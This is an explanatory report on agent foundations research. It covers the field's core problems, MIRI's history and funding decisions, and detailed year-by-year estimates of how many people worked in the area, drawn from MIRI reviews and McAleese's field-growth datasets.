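# How many people have worked on agent foundations, who paid them and how they were recruited

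## What agent foundations research is and who has hosted it

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what a reasoning, acting system is. Its researchers study what it would mean for such a system to hold sensible beliefs and make good choices, given that it is part of the world it acts on. They mostly produce definitions, theorems and puzzles, and spend little time training or testing AI models.

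The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a list of open problems by two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In July 2016 MIRI retitled the list "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel. An "aligned" system here is one that is smarter than humans and reliably pursues beneficial goals.

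### Embedded agency, logical uncertainty and decision theory

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and smaller than it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. A complete model of that world would have to include Emmy and the model itself, so it wouldn't fit in her head. This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of learning from evidence, which starts with a set of complete hypotheses and rules out those the evidence contradicts. Emmy can't store even one complete hypothesis that is true, and without a true hypothesis in the set, a Bayesian's beliefs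 can swing back and forth forever. Her model also changes the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare her to someone drawing the final route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the drawing and build so as to prove it wrong.

Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to logical or mathematical claims that one has not had time to prove or refute. One example is the unproved twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, like 11 and 13. When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a related bound on the gaps between primes, the conjecture seemed more likely than before. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) opens with the question of how much more likely, and shows why ordinary probability theory cannot answer it. Under that theory, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).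 In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, and an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of each such truth as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, she must be certain of it even if she hasn't calculated it.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Prices count as reasonable if no trader who computes quickly and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits against them. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard. Among other things, they prove that if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because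 the algorithm wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

Decision theory is the study of what it means to choose well. In this field, it mostly concerns choices where other agents can predict or copy the chooser. The central puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it this way. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the chooser would leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor has gone, and the chooser must now decide whether to take both boxes or only the opaque one.

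Causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes. The choice can't change whether the million is already in the opaque box, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of it would be, recommends taking only the opaque box. If the predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, people who take one box will average $990,000, and people who take two will average $11,000. Defenders of the causal view reply that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, and that there is no shame in losing a game with such rules. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, saying that the predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, not to how they reason, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. On their own theory, the chooser should think of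 her decision as the output of a mathematical function. If the predictor's model of her is accurate, it gives the same output, so her choice of output determines both the prediction and her act.

### Why these problems go together

The three areas overlap heavily. In Demski and Garrabrant's scheme, decision theory is one of four branches of embedded agency, and logical uncertainty is a problem inside another branch, the one about how a small agent can model a large world. (The remaining two branches concern building a smarter successor that one can trust, and keeping an agent's own parts from working against each other.)

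A toy case shows how quickly one area leads into the next. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It is a computer program that can read its own code. Suppose it works out from the code that it will take the $10, and then tries to calculate what would have happened if it had taken the $5. The usual method is to find the probability of each outcome B given the act A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). But the agent knows it won't take the $5, so P(A) is zero and the answer is 0/0, which is undefined. The question about choice therefore leads to a question about how to reason from a supposition that the agent can prove false.

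The problem is worse if the agent works by looking for proofs. Suppose it takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays better, and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5, and the statement would then be true. The first half is obviously true, and the second half is true because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" counts as true. So the agent can show that a proof of the statement would make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, guarantees that any statement for which this can be shown can itself be proved. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

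Soares and Fallenstein had already drawn the same connections in the original agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They argued that an agent reasoning about a world that contains it is inherently reasoning under logical uncertainty, since it can't compute everything its beliefs imply. They also thought that a satisfactory account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" would first need a theory of logical uncertainty.

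### Why anyone thought this bore on AI safety

Soares and Fallenstein begin their argument with the limits of testing. They describe an experiment in which a search algorithm, set to design an oscillator, instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers, a solution nobody had thought to rule out. They argue that a system smarter than its designers would find many more solutions of this kind, with much more at stake, so good behaviour in trials is weak evidence about how it will behave afterwards. In their view, designers need an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, as well as tests.

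Proponents of agent foundations explain its purpose by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but the description made clear what a practical program was approximating. Agent foundations was meant to provide a similar description of intelligence in general.

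Newcomb's problem looks less exotic in this setting too, since one can copy a program or read its code. Soares and Fallenstein ask what a program should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Under standard causal reasoning, the program should betray its copy, even though the copy is certain to do whatever the program does. They also ask what the program should do if the copy is written in another programming language, or if it matches the program's choices only 98% of the time.

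Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory, and that normal AI research might supply the missing foundations in time. They argue that where mistakes can cost lives, certain theoretical insights have to come first. This is reasonable for bridges, but whether it holds for AI depends on whether the missing theory is the kind that prevents accidents. The agenda gives reasons to hope that it is, but doesn't demonstrate it.

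Demski and Garrabrant, writing a few years later, are more guarded. They worry that people will build powerful systems while working with confused basic concepts, but they say they are not picturing an AI that fails because it is bad at counterfactuals. They liken their research to science, and most other AI safety work to engineering. They also decline to argue whether AI safety needs these insights. The field's researchers and funders were therefore betting on a long and indirect connection between this research and AI safety.

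### MIRI and the main dates

MIRI did not begin as a mathematics institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and from 2006 to 2012 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Around the turn of 2013 it sold the conference and took its present name. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in 2011, led the change from outreach to research. Nate Soares followed him in 2015, and Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023. The dates that matter for agent foundations are these:

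- **2013.** MIRI turned to full-time technical research, a change of focus that *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a year-by-year chronology, places between 2013 and 2015.
- **23 December 2014.** MIRI published the technical agenda, with six supporting papers.
- **27 July 2016.** MIRI launched its machine learning agenda and, in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), said that about half of its research time would go to it from then on.
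- **September 2016.** Garrabrant and colleagues released *Logical Induction*.
- **2017.** MIRI began a separate research push, which it left largely unpublished. It is not agent foundations, although the same organization paid for both.
- **2018.** Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* as a sequence, meaning a series of linked posts. The version in the form of a paper followed in February 2019.
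- **January 2024.** Bourgon, in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research.
- **June 2024.** MIRI and its agent foundations team parted ways, as *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) told subscribers.

### What a small field leaves open

A single decision by the leadership of one nonprofit ended that team. Abram Demski, who co-wrote the field's best-known survey, said in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (8 August 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding.

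Any small research group is vulnerable if its institute stops the work, but agent foundations was vulnerable partly by design. Soares and Fallenstein chose "uncrowded" problems, meaning ones that few others were studying and that ordinary AI research might never solve. This was a sensible way for a small institute to avoid duplicating other people's work, but it also meant that there might be few others to carry on if the institute stopped. Researchers in a large field can usually find another laboratory that wants them when theirs drops a subject, but it was much less obvious where agent foundations researchers would go.

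None of this shows that the decision was wrong, since an organization has good reason to stop paying for research it has lost confidence in. But readers who value the research will want to know how much of it was left after MIRI stopped. How such a small field came to depend on so few decisions may also matter to readers who doubt the research's value, because other young fields could end up in the same position.

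Nobody has kept an official count, so basic facts are still unsettled, including how many people have worked on agent foundations since 2013 and how far they depended on a single organization and a handful of funders. MIRI and others ran workshops, local study groups and summer fellowships to bring people in, but it is also unsettled whether those people stayed to do the research or mostly left for something else.

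## Who counts as a researcher in the area, and how they are counted

Two people could count agent foundations researchers in the same month and, without either making a mistake, get totals that differ by a factor of three or four. They may define the field differently or look for its members in different places.

### The narrow count and the broad count

The narrow count includes only people working on MIRI's original problems, which are those in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda and the largely overlapping set in *Embedded Agency*. The broad count adds people who do other theoretical work on agency for the sake of AI safety. Both exclude people who run experiments on existing AI models.

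One way to see the gap is to count names. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a survey that sorts AI safety research into agendas and names some of the people behind each. The reviewers name eight people under "agent foundations". They put three related agendas under separate headings:

- natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts and whether one mind's concepts translate into another's;
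- the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of intelligent agents;
- heuristic explanations, an attempt at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to formalize explanations of what neural networks do.

Adding these three and removing repeated names increases the list from 8 people to 20. Adding the people named under theory for aligning multiple AIs, which mostly uses game theory, brings it to 33. Kosoy's agenda could reasonably be included in the narrow list, which would then grow from 8 people to 11. The broad list is therefore three or four times as long as the narrow one. The reviewers give only "some names" for each agenda, so the lists are a better guide to this ratio than to the size of the field.

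There is a similar gap in staff counts by organization. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each AI safety organization, counting part-time workers as fractions. McAleese lists three active organizations under agent foundations, with a total of 8 FTEs: Dovetail Research with 5, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. He lists ARC, with 4, under "theoretical AI safety research", and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group, with 8, under "multi-agent alignment". Including both brings the total to 20.

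Both narrow figures are 8 by coincidence. McAleese estimated staff time at organizations, and his 8 includes CORAL, which is Kosoy's group and so falls outside the reviewers' agent foundations heading.

### Five hard cases

Definitions like these look clear until one applies them to particular people.

| Person | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| An academic decision theorist with no interest in AI | No | No |
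| A MIRI employee on unpublished work after 2017 | No | No |
| A part-time forum contributor who proves a theorem about one of MIRI's problems | Yes, for the hours worked | Yes, for the hours worked |
| A member of a university group on cooperation between AI agents | Only for work on MIRI's problems | Yes, if the work is theoretical |
| A theorist at ARC | No | Yes, though a strict reader could object |

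Both counts are based on purpose as well as topic. An academic decision theorist may spend a whole career on Newcomb's problem, which is as central to agent foundations as any topic. A count based on topic alone would include Robert Nozick, who published on the problem in 1969, and everyone who replied to him. The drawback of considering purpose is that whoever does the counting has to guess at people's motives. Some of the philosophers left out may also have given the field more ideas than some of the researchers included.

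The MIRI employee is not counted because the 2017 research push was not agent foundations. Outsiders can't check whether parts of the unpublished work were theory about agency. If they were, the broad count is somewhat too low for those years.

A theorem counts wherever it is posted, so forum contributors can count as researchers, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give them. Someone who works on the problem for five hours of a 40-hour week is one researcher in a headcount but an eighth of a full-time equivalent (FTE). Forum contributors are also easy to miss. In the 2025 review, the outputs for "tiling agents" (agents that can modify themselves without losing their goals) include a post by James Payor working through a small result, but the only person named under that heading is Abram Demski.

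Members of university groups have to be counted individually. Conitzer wrote a paper with Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld on games between programs that can simulate one another. Such games are closely related to the prisoner's dilemma between copies in MIRI's original agenda, so even the narrow count includes time spent on them. Neither count includes the time a colleague spends testing how language models cooperate.

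ARC is the hardest of the five to classify. Its theorists want to predict properties of a neural network's outputs by reasoning about the network, at least as accurately as one could by running it on a sample of inputs. This resembles logical uncertainty, which also involves making a sensible estimate of something one hasn't fully computed. But the networks they study may or may not be agents. The resemblance seems close enough to include ARC in the broad count, though a reader who takes "agency" strictly would leave it out.

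### What each method of counting gets wrong

In a 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese ranked staff pages as his most reliable source, ahead of asking employees, collecting publications and searching LinkedIn. But a counter must still decide whom to include. ARC lists five full-time researchers and four research collaborators, so a counter could report five people or nine, and McAleese's 2025 figure is four. A staff page also shows who works somewhere now, but not who worked there in 2016 or what each person works on. This matters a great deal at MIRI, which employed both the people on the 2017 push and the people on agent foundations.

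Estimating FTEs by organization should fix part of this, since the counter can include only the relevant share of each person's time, but outsiders rarely know that share. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* gave 1–10 FTEs for Alex Altair's group, now called Dovetail. Altair replied that he would call it 2, averaged over the year. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, objected to its figure of 25 FTEs for the centre and thought perhaps a quarter of them were relevant. Readers had already persuaded McAleese to cut his figure for the same centre from 10 to 4 in 2022.

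Counting people by their papers avoids the problem of employers, but it depends on finding the papers. *Methodology*, the 2025 review's account of its own procedure, describes a search for preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. The reviewers also collected all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers, along with posts from two forums. They could easily have missed a paper on logical uncertainty that used none of those phrases and was written by someone not on the list. They used only public information, and they admit that they mostly capture work one can already write a paper about, which is a serious limitation in a field where people may spend years on a question before they can state it precisely. They warn that leaving someone out is "not strong negative evidence" about that person's relevance. Adding up the agendas also counts some people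 twice, because the same person can appear under several, as Demski does.

Counting forum authors can include people who have neither an employer nor a paper. In 2022 McAleese counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety posts. A reader pointed out that about half of the year's top authors worked at organizations already in his table. McAleese then went through six months of the forum's authors by hand and produced a row called "Other" with 80 people, including independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes. This was the largest row in the table, which totalled 277 technical researchers, and its 95% range was 15 to 150.

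The count depends heavily on how active someone must be to be included. McAleese fitted Lotka's law to the forum's output. Under this law, the number of authors with X posts is C/Xⁿ, where C is the number with one post. With C = 80 and n = 2.3, the fit gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. Summing over all values of X gives roughly 115 authors, so requiring a second post would remove about 70% of them. That would exclude many casual visitors, but perhaps also people whose only post proved a good theorem.

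Self-description has the opposite weakness, since anyone can claim a label. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. He takes this as evidence that the field grew, and it probably did, but the tags can't separate newcomers from people who renamed their existing work. Surveys that ask people what they work on have the same problem. Agent foundations is also harder to count this way because MIRI only adopted the name in 2016, so earlier researchers couldn't have chosen it on a form. Many people in the broad count would probably describe their work some other way.

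### McAleese's estimates of 2022 and 2025

McAleese's 2025 dataset covers 15 years, and he explained how he built it in replies to readers. He searched for organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself. For each one, he checked the team page, LinkedIn, and what the organization had produced and who was associated with it. He told a reader that the final figure was "an intuitive guess based on this information."

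Guessing is a defensible way to estimate the size of 70 organizations, and an error of two people hardly affects a total of 604 active FTEs. The same error matters much more for agent foundations, where two people are a quarter of the 8 in McAleese's category.

A larger error is that he recorded one size for each organization and applied it to every year from its founding to its closure. The table lists MIRI as founded in 2000 with 10 FTEs, all in agent foundations. The model therefore implies 10 agent foundations researchers in 2000, before anyone had written the agenda and 13 years before MIRI began full-time technical research. McAleese's graphs begin in 2010, so they show only the last few of the years before that research began. Dovetail shows the same error on a smaller scale. McAleese lists it as founded in 2022 with 5 FTEs, so the model counts 5 in 2024, the year for which Altair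 reported 2.

Daniel, a reader who remembered the field in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he considered research on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. McAleese's model gave about 50. McAleese agreed that this was too high and blamed the model's assumption that organizations stay the same size, giving Google DeepMind as an example. He suggested that the model could instead start each organization with one FTE and have it grow steadily, but said this would misrepresent organizations that grow quickly and then level off.

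He had done something similar in 2022. That post describes growth in a straight line from zero researchers at the founding, although in 2025 McAleese recalled starting from one. If an organization founded in year *s* had *f* researchers in 2022, the older model gives it *f* × (*t* − *s*)/(2022 − *s*) in year *t*, while the newer model gives its recorded size in every year it existed. Applying both rules to McAleese's own tables for 2015 gives these figures:

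| Organization or researcher | 2025 model | 2022 model |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 6 |
| MIRI | 10 | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 6 |
| GoodAI | 5 | not in the growth table |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 1 | not in the growth table |
| Total | 56 | 22 |

The older total is consistent with Daniel's recollection, and starting each organization from one person would add only one or two to it. Most of the difference comes from DeepMind. MIRI's figure is nearly the same in both columns, so going back to the older model would barely change the early estimates for agent foundations. It would still give MIRI about 8 researchers in 2012, the year before the change of focus. The 2022 post is also inconsistent about MIRI's size. After comments from readers, McAleese cut it from 15 to 10 in his main table but left it at 15 in the table behind the growth model.

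Steady growth is the better assumption for a laboratory that started small and kept hiring. For MIRI, a founding date and a single later headcount are not enough to estimate how many researchers worked on agent foundations each year, because MIRI changed what it did in 2013, 2016 and 2017. Only a record of who did what in each year would show that number.

Readers also found reasons to think the dataset undercounts current researchers. One noticed that McAleese kept raising his estimates for past years. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. The reader suggested that each update picks up people who had been working unnoticed for years, and calculated that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from adding organizations and changing the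 growth assumption. The dataset counts five groups that he dates to 2016 at their full later size in that year, which adds 52 FTEs to the 2016 total.

Another reader objected that McAleese was counting people at AI safety organizations, and so missed academics who do the same work elsewhere. McAleese agreed. The objection applies especially to agent foundations, because the 2025 table has no row for independent researchers like the "Other" row of 2022. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions and was McAleese's example of an independent researcher in 2022, isn't in the 2025 table. The count also loses former MIRI staff. McAleese says MIRI's technical research closed in 2024, so its 10 FTEs fall to zero, even though Demski, who left MIRI that year, was still working on agent foundations in 2025.

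### Who counts as a lasting researcher

Yearly totals can't show whether people stayed; that requires tracking individuals. A field with ten researchers in both 2016 and 2020 might have kept all of them or replaced every one.

A lasting researcher is someone whose main work was still agent foundations three years after entering the field. "Main work" means more than half of a person's working time, paid or unpaid. Demski, for example, was out of a job in the summer of 2024, but he would still have counted if he spent most of his working time on the same problems. People who moved to other AI safety work belong in a separate column, because their move may satisfy a funder who wants safer AI but not one who wants more agent foundations research.

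The three-year threshold is a compromise. If the threshold were one year, someone could qualify on a single long grant before having to decide whether to stay in the area. After three years, most people will have needed a renewal, a second grant or a permanent job, so someone has had to decide that their work should continue.

A five-year threshold would require more commitment, but it would also exclude some people for reasons that have little to do with commitment. Suppose a researcher joined MIRI in mid-2020 and took a job in another field when the team left in June 2024. She would meet a one-year or three-year threshold but miss the five-year one because of a decision by MIRI's leadership. Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* in 2018 and was still working on the subject in 2025, meets all three.

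Longer thresholds also leave fewer people to judge. In October 2026, a one-year test can cover only people who entered by October 2025, a three-year test only those who entered by October 2023, and a five-year test only those who entered by October 2021. When Altair corrected the 2024 review, his group included Alfred Harwood, José Pedro Faustino and two others, and the reviewers named all four again in 2025. If they entered the field in 2024, they appear to pass the one-year test, but nobody can apply the three-year test to them until 2027.

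For workshops and fellowships, the useful measure is yield, the share of a programme's participants who become lasting researchers. If a programme has 20 participants, of whom 8 are still in the field after one year, 4 after three years and 2 after five, its yield is 20% under the three-year rule. It would be 40% with a one-year threshold and 10% with a five-year one, so the yields of two programmes are comparable only if both use the same threshold.

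The denominator must also include only participants who have had time to qualify. If the organizers added last summer's 20 participants, the yield would drop from 20% to 10% without anyone having left. In a 20-person programme, one person's change of career moves the yield by five percentage points. Someone who attended a workshop and then a fellowship can count as a success for both, so adding up every programme's successes would overstate the number of lasting researchers.

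Yield doesn't measure how much difference a programme made. A programme that admits only people already doing the research could have a high yield without teaching them anything. One for newcomers might have a low yield and still bring in two or three researchers who would otherwise never have heard of the subject.

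## How many people worked on it, from 2013 to 2026

By a narrow count, agent foundations had one full-time researcher at the start of 2014. From 2016 on, the evidence supports an estimate of 5 to 18 people in any given year, including part-timers. Even 18 people would be a small field, and the range is too wide to show whether the number grew steadily, declined slowly or stayed the same.

### One researcher in 2013, about seven by early 2017

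The early years are the easiest to count because MIRI's annual reviews name its researchers and the months they joined. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), the institute started 2014 with one full-time technical researcher, evidently Yudkowsky. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined in April 2014, and Patrick LaVictoire became the fourth in March 2015.

No other organization seems to have offered agent foundations jobs at the time. In a plan from around the middle of 2014, MIRI called itself "the only place offering such jobs". MIRI was recruiting, so it had a motive to say this, but McAleese's dataset supports the claim, since it contains no other agent foundations group founded before 2017. MIRI also hosted eight visiting researchers in 2014, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, for a few days or weeks each. If the average stay was three weeks, the eight together did about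 as much work as one person working half time for the year.

The team doubled in 2015. Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, lists LaVictoire's arrival in March, Jessica Taylor's in August, Andrew Critch's in September and Garrabrant's in December. Soares gave up research when he became executive director in June, so the year ended with six researchers: Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant. That summer Soares (2015) told donors about "a three-person research team", a few months after MIRI had reported four. Both figures could be right, because Soares had left the research team in between. A count for 2015 could therefore be three, four or six, depending on which document it uses.

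In the same year, MIRI turned its "research associates", who had mostly been unpaid collaborators, into paid part-timers based at other institutions. Malo Bourgon names six besides Garrabrant, who was an associate before he joined the staff: Stuart Armstrong, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and Kaj Sotala. He says they spent "significant amounts of time" on MIRI's projects but gives no hours. If each worked a quarter to half of a normal week, together they added 1.5 to 3 full-time equivalents to a team of six.

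In 2016 some of MIRI's researchers began working on machine learning instead of agent foundations, so the two groups have to be counted separately. Ryan Carey joined in September to help Taylor with the new machine learning agenda, and MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) counts seven research fellows and assistant fellows in March 2017. That is the six from the end of 2015 plus Carey, if nobody else had come or gone. Taylor and Carey worked on machine learning, and LaVictoire did at least partly, which leaves four people for agent foundations. MIRI had announced that half its research time would go to machine learning, which gives a similar figure of 3.5. A fair range for the year is therefore four to six, with six at the beginning and four at the end.

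Announcements of new hires are a poor guide to when people started. In August 2016, MIRI (2016) said that Demski had "signed on" and that Mihály Bárász would join "at a future date", but neither had arrived. Demski still had to finish his doctorate and planned to come in late 2016 or early 2017.

MIRI hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google, in about the spring of 2017. By July, LaVictoire and Taylor had left and Critch was on leave, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In December MIRI (2017) announced its first engineers, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, and said it wanted about ten more research staff within two years, "mostly software engineers". From then on, the size of MIRI's research team is a poor measure of how many people worked on agent foundations.

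### Why the years after 2018 are hardest

In December 2019 MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff since the end of 2017 and that a ninth would bring the total to 20 in February 2020. (One of the 20 was on a six-month trial.) Subtracting nine gives 11 researchers at the end of 2017, so by these figures the team had almost doubled.

Most of the growth was probably outside agent foundations, so counting all 20 as agent foundations researchers would be badly wrong. The new staff included Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Their skills suited the 2017 research push, which needed software, better than proving theorems about decision theory. MIRI said that a significant portion of its work was in Haskell. Evan Hubinger, another recruit, worked on how to align systems built by machine learning.

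The error would be easy to correct if MIRI had published who was doing what. But in November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep its research, both theoretical and engineering, private by default. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make on each of its problems in 2018. When he scored his predictions, he found that more of the research was non-public than he had expected, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). Outsiders have little chance of estimating the private share afterwards, since even the person leading the work didn't foresee it.

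Two years later the work was even harder to count. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that his part of the 2017 push had "largely failed". MIRI also described many other research programmes running alongside the push, said that most of that work was private by default too, and called its public work "unrepresentative of our research as a whole." Some of the staff from the 2017 push left, some tried to rescue it and some turned to other experiments. A count would miss any of them who worked on logical uncertainty in 2021 without publishing.

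The names on published work give only a minimum count. In 2018, four MIRI staff members published results on its agent foundations problems: Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen. So did Armstrong and Kosoy, who were still associates; Alex Appel, a contractor and summer intern; and Alex Mennen, another summer intern. The 2020 update lists only two staff members with public work of this kind, Garrabrant and Demski, along with Kosoy, Appel and Armstrong. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen, who aren't listed, may have stopped or may have kept working without publishing.

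The maximum is even less certain. An estimate for 2018 is nine, which is the 11 researchers MIRI had at the end of 2017 minus the two known engineers. This assumes that none of the three people hired during 2018 went into theory. For later years, the only available maximum is McAleese's rough figure of 10 for the whole agent foundations side of MIRI.

Job titles would not have helped much with the count either. MIRI explained in 2019 that its management was flat and that its more mathematical research followed each researcher's own view of the problem. Demski, for example, decided around December 2018 that he had been wrong to treat learning and decision-making as separate problems, and moved towards Kosoy's approach. He stayed within agent foundations, but somebody else could have left it without a change of job title.

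The team left in 2024. MIRI gave no headcount in its June 2024 newsletter and wrote only that the team included "Scott Garrabrant and others", which, read literally, means at least three people.

### The groups outside MIRI

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three organizations that have worked mainly on agent foundations and describes all three as active in 2025. His figures end that year, so they don't show whether each group was still running in late 2026.

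CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's group and pursues her learning-theoretic agenda. McAleese lists it as founded in 2017, with two full-time equivalents. Adding those two to MIRI's total for 2018 to 2020 could easily count the same people twice, because MIRI described Kosoy as one of its research associates in all three years, and her collaborator Appel was a MIRI contractor in 2018. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the true state of the world may not be among the hypotheses one is considering, and MIRI presented it as some of its own most interesting public work of 2020.

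McAleese says that Dovetail Research, Alex Altair's group, was founded in 2022 and had five full-time equivalents in 2025. Altair's own figure for 2024 was two, so if both are right, the group more than doubled in a year. There is no comparable evidence of growth for any other group outside MIRI.

McAleese's table lists Orthogonal, which Tamsin Leake founded in 2023, with one full-time equivalent. An organization that small is hard to tell apart from an independent researcher, except that it has a name and so gets listed in datasets. Several former MIRI researchers may be doing just as much work without being listed.

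The broad count includes larger groups. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has four full-time equivalents working on theoretical explanations of neural networks. Vincent Conitzer's university group, which McAleese dates to 2022, has eight and studies cooperation between AI agents. Some of that work is experimental, so eight is a maximum. Softmax, founded in 2025 with three, is in the same "multi-agent alignment" category as Conitzer's group.

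The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), based in London, also belongs in the broad count for earlier years. It brought together the work of two older organizations on "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on a very large scale. It had about 10 full-time equivalents in late 2020, and its main research topic was cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI. McAleese lists it among the non-technical organizations in 2025, with a count of five. The center may have shrunk, or he may have counted only its researchers. Because it is not in the technical table, a broad count taken from that table alone will miss some people who study how AI agents bargain and threaten.

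### The count year by year

The table below uses the narrow count and gives the number of people rather than full-time equivalents, because hours are rarely known. The last column includes MIRI's paid associates, contractors and interns, as well as visitors and people with no employer.

| Year | MIRI staff | Other groups | Independents and part-timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1, from MIRI's 2014 review | Unknown | Unknown |
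| 2014 | 1–3, from MIRI's 2014 review | 0, from MIRI's mid-2014 plan | Up to 8, briefly, from MIRI's 2014 review |
| 2016 | 4–6, from Malo Bourgon and MIRI's 2016 review | Unknown | 2–6, from Malo Bourgon and MIRI's 2016 review |
| 2018 | 4–9, from MIRI's 2018 review and MIRI's 2019 fundraiser | 0–2, overlapping with the next column, from McAleese | 4, from MIRI's 2018 review |
| 2020 | 2–10, from MIRI's 2020 update and McAleese | 0–2, overlapping with the next column, from McAleese | 3, from MIRI's 2020 update |
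| 2023 | 3–10, from MIRI's June 2024 newsletter and McAleese | 3–8, from McAleese | Unknown |
| 2025 | 0, from MIRI's June 2024 newsletter | 8, from McAleese | 1–10, from MIRI's June 2024 newsletter and McAleese |
| 2026 | 0, if MIRI has not restarted the work | Unknown | Unknown |

The low figure of two for part-timers in 2016 counts only Kosoy and Armstrong, whom MIRI's review of that year mentions as associates. The high figure includes all six part-timers from 2015, on the assumption that they carried on. For 2023, the low figure for other groups counts two people at CORAL and one at Orthogonal, and leaves out Dovetail because its size that year is a guess. The last cell for 2025 has the widest range in the table, from one person (Demski) to 10, which is McAleese's figure for the whole MIRI team.

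Adding across the rows gives 6 to 12 people in 2016, 8 to 13 in 2018, 5 to 13 in 2020, 6 to 18 in 2023 and 9 to 18 in 2025. The ranges for 2016 and 2025 overlap, so they don't show that the field grew. The rise in their midpoints, from 9 to about 13, isn't evidence of growth either, because the midpoint of a range as wide as 1–10 isn't a reliable estimate.

Counting each person once, whatever the year, gives a total of 25. According to MIRI's reviews, ten of its staff did agent foundations research: Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen. Armstrong, Kosoy, Kumar, Sotala, Appel and Mennen held other paid positions, and MIRI had three research interns in 2015. Five more people were at Dovetail and one was at Orthogonal.

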